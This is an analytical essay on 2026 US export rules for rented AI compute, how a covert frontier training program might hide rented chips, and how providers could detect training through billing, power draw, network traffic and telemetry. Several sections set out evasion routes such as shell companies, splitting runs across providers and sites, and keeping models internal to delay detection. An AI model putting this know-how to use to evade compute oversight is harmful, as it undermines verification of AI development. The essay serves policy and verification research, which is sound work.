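WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", and the deals described in the press are far above it. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells in Indonesia come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. A cluster of 8,000 B200s, the smallest size that Moonshot reportedly discussed in Europe, would be 24 times the limit. Renting 758 H100s, which is roughly the limit, costs about $1.45 million for thirty days at Spheron's hourly list price, a modest sum for a serious AI developer. The limit is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import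 each year without a license, although that allowance applied to chips shipped to a buyer, while the new limit covers computing power made available to restricted customers.

TPP is a rate of calculation, so the threshold depends on how much capacity a company rents, not how long it rents it. A restricted company that rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it despite doing several hundred times as much computing.

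It is less clear whether BIS will add together the capacity that unrelated companies rent at one site. Suppose five unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H100s in the same building. Together they have 15.8 million TPP, but none has more than 3.2 million. BIS's preamble refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. WilmerHale describes a total for all the restricted companies at a site, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a single company. On WilmerHale's reading, an operator with many small Chinese customers would need a license even if it had no large one.

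### Linked data centers and indirect customers

Capacity in different buildings counts together if the buildings are "linked data centers." Morrison Foerster summarizes the definition as facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough, and the summary doesn't mention common ownership. Moonshot's reported arrangement for training Kimi K3, with engineers tuning the network between separate data centers, would probably fit this definition.

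The rule also covers access through intermediaries other than resellers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble, in which BIS includes a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. The first two cases are easy to understand, since a Singapore contractor that trains a model ordered by a Shanghai company is doing that company's work.

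Providing models is a much broader category. Read literally, it could cover a European developer that rents chips to train its own model and later licenses the model to a Chinese manufacturer. The cloud provider would then have to know who its customer sells to as well as who owns it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give providers the right to ask for this information.

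Using foreign-made servers does not avoid the rule either. The regulations ordinarily exempt a foreign product if its share of controlled American content is small enough, under what is called the "de minimis" allowance. Companies can't use the allowance here if they know, at any point in the supply chain, that the product is for the restricted use. A TSMC-made accelerator also remains under American jurisdiction after a Taiwanese or Malaysian company builds it into a server.

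### Changes of use after the chips arrive

Licensing chips only when they are shipped would do little if an operator could import them for local banks and rent them to ByteDance a month later. BIS closed this gap using an existing legal category. The regulations cover transfers within a foreign country as well as shipments between countries, and a change in an item's use can count as a transfer. BIS now treats a switch from a permitted use to the restricted use as a transfer, so the operator needs a license before making the switch, even though the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner.

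The duty falls on whoever has or is responsible for the chips. According to WilmerHale, that includes a data center operator that had no part in importing them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier that ships covered items without needing a license must tell the recipient that it will need one to later provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers. This notice makes it hard for the buyer to claim ignorance afterwards.

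An operator may also exceed the limit gradually. Suppose a provider in Thailand rents 600 H100s, or 9.5 million TPP, to a Chinese customer. It can do this without a license, but if the customer then asks for 200 more, the total would be 12.7 million, which is over the limit, and the provider would need a license to supply them.

### The exception for recommender systems

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. Such a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The data center can supply computing power for a qualifying system without a license, but the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. BIS has posted instructions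 for these reports on its website and warns that they may change.

The exception matters most to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos, and to Alibaba, which runs online shops. BIS justifies it by saying that recommender systems don't pose the same national security threat as advanced models. But recommender systems and language models can run on the same kind of accelerator, and both companies reportedly trained language models in Southeast Asia. A cluster used both to rank videos and to train ByteDance's Doubao would not qualify. Enforcing the condition requires knowing what the customer runs, and the exporter that files the report may never have had access to the machines.

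### Ninety days for existing sites

Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted customers before publication have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, BIS says, they will "face future export restrictions." Shipments already on their way on 19 November have a separate 30-day grace period.

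The provision for existing sites is one of the least clear parts of the rule. BIS does not define "significant", though WilmerHale thinks it probably means above the 12 million threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it an open question which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. WilmerHale also points out that BIS doesn't say which prohibition an operator would be breaking if it carried on after February. A license permits something that the regulations would otherwise forbid, and it is hard to see what they would forbid when the chips have already arrived and neither their use nor their user is changing.

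"Future export restrictions" sounds like a threat to deny the operator more chips, rather than to penalize it for using the ones it has. If so, an operator that expects to buy the next generation of Nvidia hardware has a strong reason to apply, and one that doesn't has much less to fear. Moonshot dropped its planned Indonesian deal after BIS issued the rule, without waiting for clarification.

### Licenses for five countries

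Separately from the data center control, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. The requirement applies whoever the data center's customers are. A Malaysian-owned cloud operator that could have imported a server of eight H100s without a license in 2024 now needs one, even to serve only Malaysian hospitals. BIS will review applications case by case and will consider how well the country enforces export controls and how much it cooperates with American investigators.

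Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, do not need this license if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report identifying the parties, their parents, the product, the quantity and its TPP. This exemption favors Oracle and Microsoft over local operators in Johor or Jakarta, but the data center control still applies to them because it has no exception for American companies. An American operator can import chips into Johor with only the report if its customers are unrestricted, but it needs a license if it intends to provide more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance there.

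A sale like the one to Indosat would now fall under both license requirements. The seller would need a license because of the destination, since Indosat is Indonesian, and because of the customer, since INF Tech is Chinese and the cluster is well over the limit.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers the United Arab Emirates, another large buyer of AI chips. Holland & Knight reports that the rule also requires a license there, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names only the other five countries in the rule's opening summary, as do the summaries from Morrison Foerster, WilmerHale and Katten. BIS had also announced in July 2026 that it would significantly upgrade the Emirates' export control status. Holland & Knight lists the Emirates apart from the five, with a different exception, so they are probably subject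 to separate terms and are not among the countries that BIS singled out for diversion. Exporters may still need a license to ship there.

The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

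### Data centers inside the United States

The data center control does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia or Texas. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review explain that Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips installed in an American data center have never left the United States. In the rule's notes and preamble, BIS also refers specifically to "foreign" data centers and to sites outside the United States.

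A restricted company may need no license under this rule to use a large cluster in the United States, even though it needs one for a smaller cluster in Malaysia. This is partly because BIS based the control on its power over exports, and renting a domestic cluster involves no export. There is also less need for a license, because American authorities can subpoena a domestic provider or search its premises, which they can't do in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act addresses remote access itself, so it is a more natural basis for covering domestic rentals. Until Congress passes something like it, what a restricted company can rent in the United States depends on other laws and on how cautious the provider is.

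The rule also does not cover clusters below the threshold, unless BIS has told a company that it needs a license for a particular customer or destination. It does not cover chips too weak for BIS's advanced categories either.

### The over-50-percent test

BIS's most disputed claim, made in the preamble, is that the 2023 control was never limited to companies that received chips. On this reading, a shipment is "for" a restricted company if the company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or if it was the data center's only or main remote user, meaning it used "greater than 50 percent of total compute." BIS says companies in violation should report themselves.

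The old control and the new one therefore cover different rentals. If a small operator with 100 H100s rents 60 of them to a company in Shanghai, the company has less than 1 million TPP, far below the new threshold, but uses 60 percent of the site. On BIS's reading, the operator's supplier needed a license if it knew of the arrangement. If an operator with 100,000 H100s rents 5,000 to the same company, the company has 79 million TPP, far above the new threshold, but uses only 5 percent of the site, so the old control would not apply. BIS's claim thus most affects sites built around one Chinese tenant.

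Several of the reported deals look like that. If the Financial Times is right that Tencent had most of the Osaka site to itself, Datasection's chips were "for" Tencent under BIS's reading and needed a license from the start. Datasection says the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips, which may mean BIS did not apply this test at the time. Indosat reportedly bought its 32 racks only after the seller had found a customer, INF Tech, to rent them. Whether INF Tech had more than half of the "total compute" depends on whether the data center means the racks, the building or everything Indosat runs on the site, which BIS's test, as Holland & Knight quotes it, does not specify.

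BIS's reading has some merit. "For" is broader than "to", and BIS could have written "to" in 2023 if it had meant only the recipient. If a customer signs first and the operator then buys exactly the cluster the customer wanted, it is natural to say that the operator bought it for the customer.

The history counts against BIS, however. The agency had twice told companies that supplying computing capacity was outside the regulations, and it did not withdraw that advice in 2023. When it wanted buyers to promise not to rent infrastructure to outsiders, it said so explicitly in the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 it restated the 2023 requirement in guidance written to clear up confusion and did not mention rentals or a 50 percent share. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review mock the claim that the prohibition had been there all along, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past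 deployments "contestable." A company accused of violating the 2023 control in 2024 would have a good argument that it had not received fair notice.

The claim also fits poorly with the 90 days, because BIS is inviting existing sites to apply for permission to continue while telling some of them that they have been in breach for up to three years. An operator that applies has to describe its Chinese customers to the agency that may penalize it for having supplied them. Operators with one dominant tenant are the most likely to hesitate, though BIS most wants to hear from them.

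### Whether BIS can regulate a service

BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its case is fairly strong for new shipments, because the license attaches to the chip and BIS has long made licenses depend on what the recipient will do with an item. Its October 2022 controls already restricted chips for use in supercomputers, and whether a data center will serve restricted customers is a similar question. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains the rule's rationale: remote access is a form of diversion that can raise the same concerns as shipping the chips directly to China.

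WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports everything in the rule. As the firm reads it, BIS appears to be regulating both the export of chips and a service that companies outside the United States provide. BIS had advised for years that this service was outside its regulations, and it supported a bill that Congress described as expanding the agency's powers. Its support for the bill suggests that it lacked the authority but does not prove it, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, if only to avoid a lawsuit.

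BIS has a harder case when a chip changes use than when it is newly shipped, because it has to argue that the chip is transferred when its owner signs a new customer. The regulations treat a change of use as a transfer, but an operator could reply that it has always used the chip the same way, by renting it out, and that only the name on the contract has changed. BIS would answer that the chip now has a new end user. This argument is stronger when one company rents whole servers for years than when hundreds of customers share them by the hour.

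The requirement that existing sites get a license to continue has the weakest basis. Because nothing at those sites moves or changes, the license would cover the service itself, which BIS used to say it did not regulate. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position without entirely abandoning it. Rentals to unrestricted customers, and small rentals to restricted ones, remain outside the rule.

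A court may not settle these questions soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal rules, so an operator might have to wait until BIS penalized it and then contest the penalty. The Remote Access Security Act, if passed, would strengthen BIS's authority from then on but would do little to support its claims about rentals since 2023.

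Few operators are likely to take that risk, because a provider in Johor that believes BIS has overreached still has to buy its next chips from Nvidia or AMD, and BIS's power over those sales is much harder to dispute.

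## What a covert frontier program is, and how much compute it would have to rent

Anyone who wanted to train a frontier model in secret on rented chips would need a provider that was fooled or willing to risk losing its supply of new chips. How hard this would be depends on whom the customer is hiding from and how much compute the training takes.

### Hidden from whom

Renting increases the number of people who might find out about a covert program, and those people have different interests.

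The provider is closest to the work, since it signs the contract, sends the bills and runs the machines. It has no authority over the program, so a customer that hides the work from it usually fears that it will tell someone else or end the service. A provider that approves of the work, or depends on one customer for most of its revenue, might help hide it.

The provider's government can question the provider and search its premises, but it may not object to the work. Malaysia's trade ministry said in 2025 that data centers there could make their own commercial decisions, so a Chinese customer in Johor had little reason to hide from the Malaysian government.

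The United States has leverage because American companies design most of the chips. Its data center control depends on who the customer is and how much it rents. A provider can rent 80,000 chips to a German developer without breaching the limit, as long as the developer isn't working for a Chinese company. A program hiding from the US government therefore mainly has to hide who owns it.

Inspectors of an international AI agreement would instead look for unregistered clusters and unreported training runs. No such agreement is in force, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a detailed draft of one. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to halt the development of AI systems far more capable than people. According to MIRI's *Catching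 illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), countries would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is 253,440 TPP, or about a forty-seventh of the American limit. Developers would also have to report any training run above 10²² operations, including the code, according to MIRI's answer to critics who expect countries to cheat. MIRI also wants members to check that countries outside the agreement aren't using members' chips remotely. Under rules like these, an American company training a forbidden model in Texas would have to hide it, just as a Chinese company in Malaysia would.

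Those who might break an agreement restricting frontier AI research include state programs with strong security and perhaps secret data centers, established AI companies that inspectors already know about, and academics with few resources (Scher, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). The academics couldn't pay for a frontier training run, but a state could. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and potentially billions more on defeating verification.

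### Unadvertised, disguised and covert

A rental is covert if an authority that learned the facts could forbid or stop the work, and the customer is hiding them for that reason. Secrecy alone isn't enough, since many companies keep their suppliers confidential. If disclosure would only bring some unwelcome press coverage, the rental is merely unadvertised. It is disguised if the customer has misled someone about who it is or what it is doing, even though no authority forbids the work.

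Suppose a company in Shenzhen rented 5,000 B200s in Malaysia in early 2026, under its own name, to train a language model, and asked the provider not to mention this publicly. The provider knew all of this, and the rental was lawful as BIS then enforced the rules, so the program was unadvertised but not covert. In December 2026 the company asks for 5,000 more. The provider's supplier now needs a license to ship them, because the first 5,000 chips are already 15 times the limit. If the provider tells the supplier that the customer is Singaporean, the program becomes covert toward the United States, though not toward the provider.

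Suppose a start-up in Shanghai rents 200 H100s through a shell company because it fears bad publicity, and the provider doesn't find out who owns the shell. The rental is well below the American limit and no law forbids the training, so it counts as disguised. Alibaba's reported contract with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company was disguised if Megaspeed didn't know who was behind the shell, and unadvertised if it did.

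A third program belongs to a government that has signed an agreement to halt frontier training. It rents 80,000 B200s in a country outside the agreement, from a provider that knows their purpose and doesn't mind. The program is hidden only from the agreement's inspectors, not from the provider or the provider's government, and the United States may have no objection to the customer.

A program can also become covert, or stop being covert, when the law changes, even if the customer does nothing differently.

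### The argument against renting

The case that a covert program should avoid rented chips has three premises and a conclusion:

1. At frontier scale, the provider can see enough of the work to recognize it.
2. The provider must know whose work it is.
3. The provider or a government can stop the work.
4. A program that has to stay hidden and run without interruption should therefore not rent.

For the United States, the second premise is nearly enough on its own. A provider that knows its customer is Chinese and is renting 5,000 B200s can recognize a problem whatever the chips are computing, unless the customer claims the exception for recommender systems. Under an agreement like MIRI's, the first premise matters more, because inspectors would object to the training no matter who paid for it.

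The third premise also applies to lawful programs. Oracle reportedly cancelled its lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern, even though nothing about the lease was hidden from them. A covert program risks losing its lease in the same way, and it also risks being discovered.

The conclusion assumes that the provider will act on what it knows or pass it on, and the friendly provider in the third example would do neither. It also assumes that the provider actually knows what it is required to know, but "must know" in the second premise describes a duty, which a provider may carry out badly.

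The conclusion also depends on the program's main alternative, which is to own chips and hide them. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its proposed agreement, and stresses that nobody knows the number. With the assumptions used below, a run as large as the one for xAI's Grok 4 would take about a month on 500,000 H100s and more than four and a half years on 10,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to monitor chips jointly. The group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a program hiding the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both forecasts assume agreements that don't exist, so they are weak evidence about hiding chips today. They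 suggest, though, that a hidden stock of chips could be too small to be much use, in which case renting might look better despite its drawbacks.

### Who holds this view and who doubts it

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, came closest to making the whole argument. In advising BIS on whether to restrict rentals, they argued that a seller loses control of a chip, but a provider knows how much each customer uses, can find out who the customer is and can shut off access at any time. They thought runs above 10²⁶ operations should be easy to detect, because fewer than a dozen developers carried out such runs, and each run cost hundreds of millions of dollars and needed more than 10,000 chips on one fast network. They concluded that the United States should monitor rentals and restrict them selectively rather than ban them.

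Heim and Egan were advising on export policy and didn't consider whether a covert program should rent. They also recognized weaknesses in their case. A customer might use a shell company, or split its work among several providers so that none saw the total. They proposed requiring providers to identify the people behind a company and to share some information with each other.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues developed the idea into a general proposal for providers to keep records, check on customers and enforce rules. They judge that providers could probably tell large-scale training from other work with information they mostly have already, though this is more complicated when the provider belongs to the AI company or is closely tied to it. Both papers describe what providers could do if governments required it, not what they already do.

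Tan is more doubtful. He notes that foreign customers can spread a frontier training run over several clusters, hide their ownership behind anonymous companies and mask their locations. Providers also generally say that they don't monitor customers' work, though he thinks they have the technical means. But he also argues that rentals may let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing. American law allows the agencies to collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. He suspects this is why Chinese companies prefer third countries. If he is right, some customers already treat the provider's location as a security question.

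Researchers who study how to verify international agreements tend to treat rentals as one source of evidence among several. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could look for chip rentals in financial records, and that investigators could run sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent to a secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, which an inspector could doubt without seeing the code.

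### The size of a frontier run

The example of $1 billion is about right. The arithmetic below starts from the American limit of 12 million TPP. Dividing by 16 bits gives the number of operations:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

Chips in a training cluster don't reach their peak speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If they average 35 percent of the peak for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds, the cluster performs this many operations:

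7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 7,776,000 × 0.35 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch was still publishing a summary in July 2026 that listed this as the largest known training run. The estimate is about 245 times what a cluster at the limit could do in 90 days. The table shows what runs of different sizes would need under the same assumptions, with costs based on Spheron's November 2026 price of $2.65 per H100-hour.

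| Training run | Operations | Multiple of the US limit | B200s for 90 days | H100s for 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster at the limit | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 333 | 758 | $4.3 million |
| Slightly larger than Llama 3 70B | 10²⁵ | 5 | 1,600 | 3,700 | $21 million |
| Heim and Egan's threshold for detection | 10²⁶ | 49 | 16,000 | 37,000 | $210 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 245 | 82,000 | 186,000 | $1.1 billion |
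| Ten times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2,450 | 820,000 | 1.9 million | $11 billion |

The totals are sensitive to the assumptions. Heim and Egan assumed that chips would run at 40 percent of their peak, which would reduce the number of B200s needed for Grok 4 from 82,000 to 71,000. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the number needed, because the chips do twice as many operations a second at that precision. At the prices CodeSOTA listed in April, from $1.65 to $6.88 an hour, Grok 4's run would cost between $660 million and $2.8 billion. A customer renting on this scale would negotiate its own price and probably choose newer chips.

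Even with these changes, the run would be large. If the customer used H100s, the chips would draw up to 130 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. This one customer would also account for about 15 percent of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent in total.

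Most of the reported rentals are well short of this. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells in Indonesia could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so a run like Grok 4's would take the company almost nine years. The 15,000 chips that Tencent reportedly rented through Datasection would need at least a year. If Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent was for B200s or better chips, its 100,000 chips would have been enough.

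Grok 4 is also an old benchmark. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about ten times the size of Grok 4's, as in the last row of the table. Developers seldom publish these figures, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the trend has held. If it has, matching the largest run would take 1.9 million H100s for three months, more than all the chips Chinese firms are thought to rent. The largest data centers are growing fast enough to make a run of that size plausible. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the biggest data center at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin should be able to complete more than 225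 a month by the end of 2027.

### Capable models from smaller runs

A program could come near the most capable level with less computing than the largest run uses. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored nearly as high as the leading American models even though the company had trouble finding chips. Nobody has published how much computing Moonshot used. If K3 used a tenth as much as its American rivals, a covert program that copied its methods might need tens of thousands of chips rather than hundreds of thousands.

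Much smaller models are still useful. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3 70B and the Chinese model Yi Lightning, both from 2024, each took slightly less than 10²⁵ operations to train. A customer could train a model of that size in 90 days on about 1,600 B200s. This would be about five times the American limit, but the run would cost around $21 million, and Heim and Egan's reasons for expecting providers to notice wouldn't apply. The model would be far behind the frontier in 2026.

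The argument therefore depends on scale, which is both its strength and its main weakness. A customer that rents 80,000 chips has to negotiate at length, and several companies in the supply chain will know that an unusually large customer exists, while a customer that rents 1,600 is one of many. Where a covert program falls between the two depends on how efficient its methods are, which outsiders find hard to judge.

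Falling prices also weaken any test based on cost. In 2023 Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $350 million at $5 per H100-hour. At $2.65 per H100-hour, the same run costs about $186 million. That is still a conspicuous sum, but more companies can afford it.

### What a program needs besides the final run

The final training run is the largest single job but only part of the work. Before it, researchers test changes to the model and the training method, mostly on small models. According to Scher, a 2025 study by Barnett found that developers had worked out about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. At 35 percent of peak speed, one server of eight H100s can run that many operations in a little over four days, for about $2,100 at Spheron's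 price. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

Larger tests come next, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a big one. Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important techniques changes with the scale of training. A covert program could do early research on rented servers almost anywhere without attracting notice, but would become steadily more visible as it approached a final run.

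Developers also use finished models to produce training data, by having them write examples, attempt problems and grade the answers. This is inference, and it can run on scattered chips because each answer is separate from the others. Serving the public takes much more inference, as Moonshot found when it ran short of chips after launching K3. A covert program could avoid that demand by using its models only internally. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a violator who did so, for example to speed up its own AI research, could delay the effects on society that would otherwise reveal the violation.

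The compute a program needs beyond its final training run is hard to determine. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. King counted roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the leading American chip designers by then, so OpenAI's share would be two to three million, more than ten times the number needed to complete Grok 4's training run in 90 days. Much of that presumably served customers, so a covert program would need a smaller multiple of the chips its final run needs.

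Even if experiments and data generation took only as many operations as the final run, spread evenly over the nine months before it, they would occupy about 27,000 B200s for that time and double the bill to more than $2 billion. The program would also have to stay hidden for a year rather than three months, giving each provider more time to notice it or end the contract.

A program could rent fewer chips for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs. Doubling the length of the final run to 180 days would halve the number of B200s to 41,000. But if the run took a year, rivals would probably have overtaken the model by the time it was finished.

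### Training across separate sites

Dividing a run among several data centers would reduce what each provider sees. But the chips have to pool their results after every batch, and the amount of data they exchange grows with the size of the model. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending that once over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection would take half an hour, and a training run involves many thousands of exchanges.

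Researchers have found two main ways around this. One is to let each site train its own copy of the model for many batches before the sites combine their results. This cuts the traffic but lets the copies diverge, so the developer may need more computing to reach the same quality. The other is to give each site a different part of the model and pass intermediate results between them, but the sites then spend more time waiting for each other's results. Compressing the data helps in both cases but reduces accuracy somewhat.

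The efficiency lost by training across a few large sites may be acceptable if they have fast private connections. Moonshot, a near-frontier developer, has already trained K3 across sites, if The Information's account is right, though nobody has published how much efficiency it lost. Epoch AI expects that developers may spread training over more clusters once they can no longer make runs longer.

Using thousands of small sites over ordinary internet connections is much harder. MIRI studied this because its draft agreement would have let someone train a model on many clusters that were each too small to require registration. A MIRI researcher reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well the methods would work at scales nobody had tried. As a result, MIRI changed the draft to limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their computing power. It calculates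 that this change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

MIRI concludes that someone would probably discover such a network, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and any one of them might report it. This is reasonable, but the published summary doesn't give the original cost, which the new limit doubles, and the calculation extrapolates from smaller experiments. The study also assumes that the evader owns the hardware. A renter wouldn't need to send technicians, but it would need contracts with many providers, each with its own records of the customer.

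Even if ten providers shared the 82,000 B200s for a run like Grok 4's, each would be renting out more than 24 times the American limit, and the sites would probably count together as linked data centers. If the divided run were only 70 percent as efficient as one on a single cluster, it would need about 117,000 B200s.

Splitting a training run across many small clusters weakens some detection methods more than others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the growing success of such training as a real problem for finding secret sites. Whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip would still be useful, because neither depends on cluster size. For a program that rents, the equivalent records are contracts and payments, and each added provider creates more of them.

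## What a provider can see of its customer's work

A cloud provider doesn't normally read its customers' code or data, but it knows how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and roughly how heavily the customer uses them. The argument against running a covert program on rented chips is based on the premise that this information is enough for the provider to recognize frontier-scale work.

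A provider's equipment determines what it could learn about a customer's work, but its business and its promises to customers determine what it checks, and the law determines what it must report. A provider might have every measurement needed to recognize a training run, use those measurements only to find faulty network cables, and have no duty to tell anyone.

The idea of monitoring computing power to enforce AI rules is only a few years old. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed it as a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. The same year, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim suggested that companies that rent out large amounts of computing power should identify their customers and keep records. They left room to extend these duties to technology companies that use their own chips. In 2024 Heim and colleagues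 reviewed the measurements that providers already have. Until 2026, though, researchers had done little to test whether such measurements can identify training that a customer is trying to hide.

### Contracts and bills

To bill a customer, the provider has to record which chips the customer uses and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. They call estimating a customer's computing from these records "compute accounting." In its simplest form, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the rental to get the most computing the customer could have done.

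A provider's bills are better for ruling out a large training run than for confirming one. If a customer rents 1,600 B200s for 90 days, the chips can perform at most 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits. Training Grok 4 took about 18 times as many, so the customer can't have used the chips to train a model on that scale. A customer that rented 82,000 B200s for the same period could have trained such a model, but it could also have spent the 90 days answering prompts for the public.

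A provider can partly infer a customer's plans from the network the customer requests. A customer that asks for tens of thousands of accelerators on a single high-bandwidth network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run, because a chatbot service doesn't need such a network.

### Power draw

Accelerators draw far more power when working than when idle, so a provider can tell from its electricity meters whether a customer is using its chips. The meters give only a rough idea of how much computing the chips are doing, because power doesn't rise in proportion to the work. Measurements of a single chip reveal more.

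Training and inference both run data forward through the model, but only training then works backward to calculate changes to the parameters and apply them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update distinguishes training most clearly. The chip draws less power for a moment at the end of each step, probably because the speed of its memory limits the update.

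Researchers clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered training and inference with seventeen openly available language models, as well as 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models with no recordings in its training data.

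Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work that an operator had declared and had software flag anything that looked different, rather than giving a classifier examples of forbidden training. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 and a small model of 168 million parameters, with inference and idling as the declared work. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

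That is a low rate for one chip, but at the same rate a cluster of 82,000 chips would produce more than 9,000 false alarms an hour. A provider could probably ignore alarms on a few scattered chips, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips synchronized. But neither study measured more than one chip, so it is unclear how well this would work.

Both methods need a sensor on the cable that feeds each monitored chip. An outside inspector would need access to the building to install one, and perhaps a permanent presence there. A cloud provider already owns the servers and could fit sensors to a sample of them before the customer arrives. The customer's control over the software wouldn't affect the readings.

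### Network traffic

Training on many servers produces heavy, regular traffic because the chips pool their results after every batch. The provider's switches carry this traffic and can record which machines exchanged data, when and how much, without recording the data itself.

In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) reconstructed customers' training jobs from records of traffic through network switches. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, wanted to find out why jobs ran slowly on a platform whose customers kept the details of their work private. Their software first groups chips that exchange data with each other. It then merges groups that occupy the same servers, because data moving between chips inside a server never reaches a switch. Finally, it looks for the burst of traffic that ends each training step.

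The software identified 19 training jobs from one minute of traffic on a cluster of 2,880 chips, and the researchers checked these with the customers. It correctly worked out how the customers had divided the training among their chips on five jobs of 1,024 chips each. It also reconstructed the timing of another 1,024-chip job with an error below 0.3 percent.

This is good evidence that a provider can follow a large run without access to the customer's software, and the clusters were much larger than those in the power experiments. But the researchers knew that the platform was for training, the customers weren't trying to hide anything, and the researchers didn't test whether the software would mistake other work for training. A model too large for one server also sends data between servers when it answers prompts, so grouping chips by their traffic wouldn't be enough to distinguish that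 from training. The burst at the end of each step is more specific to training.

Providers also meter the data entering and leaving their data centers. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to exchange little data with the outside, whereas a public chatbot constantly receives prompts and sends answers. Thousands of busy chips with little internet traffic would therefore suggest training, though a customer generating training data or running scientific simulations might look much the same.

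### Chip telemetry

Accelerators continually produce readings, called telemetry, which include how busy they are, how much memory they are using and how hot they are. Providers use telemetry for maintenance. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that many already collected technical data from servers and clusters to understand customers' workloads and improve the service.

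Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether telemetry readings can identify training. Rahman works at MIRI, which has proposed an agreement that would depend on being able to do so.

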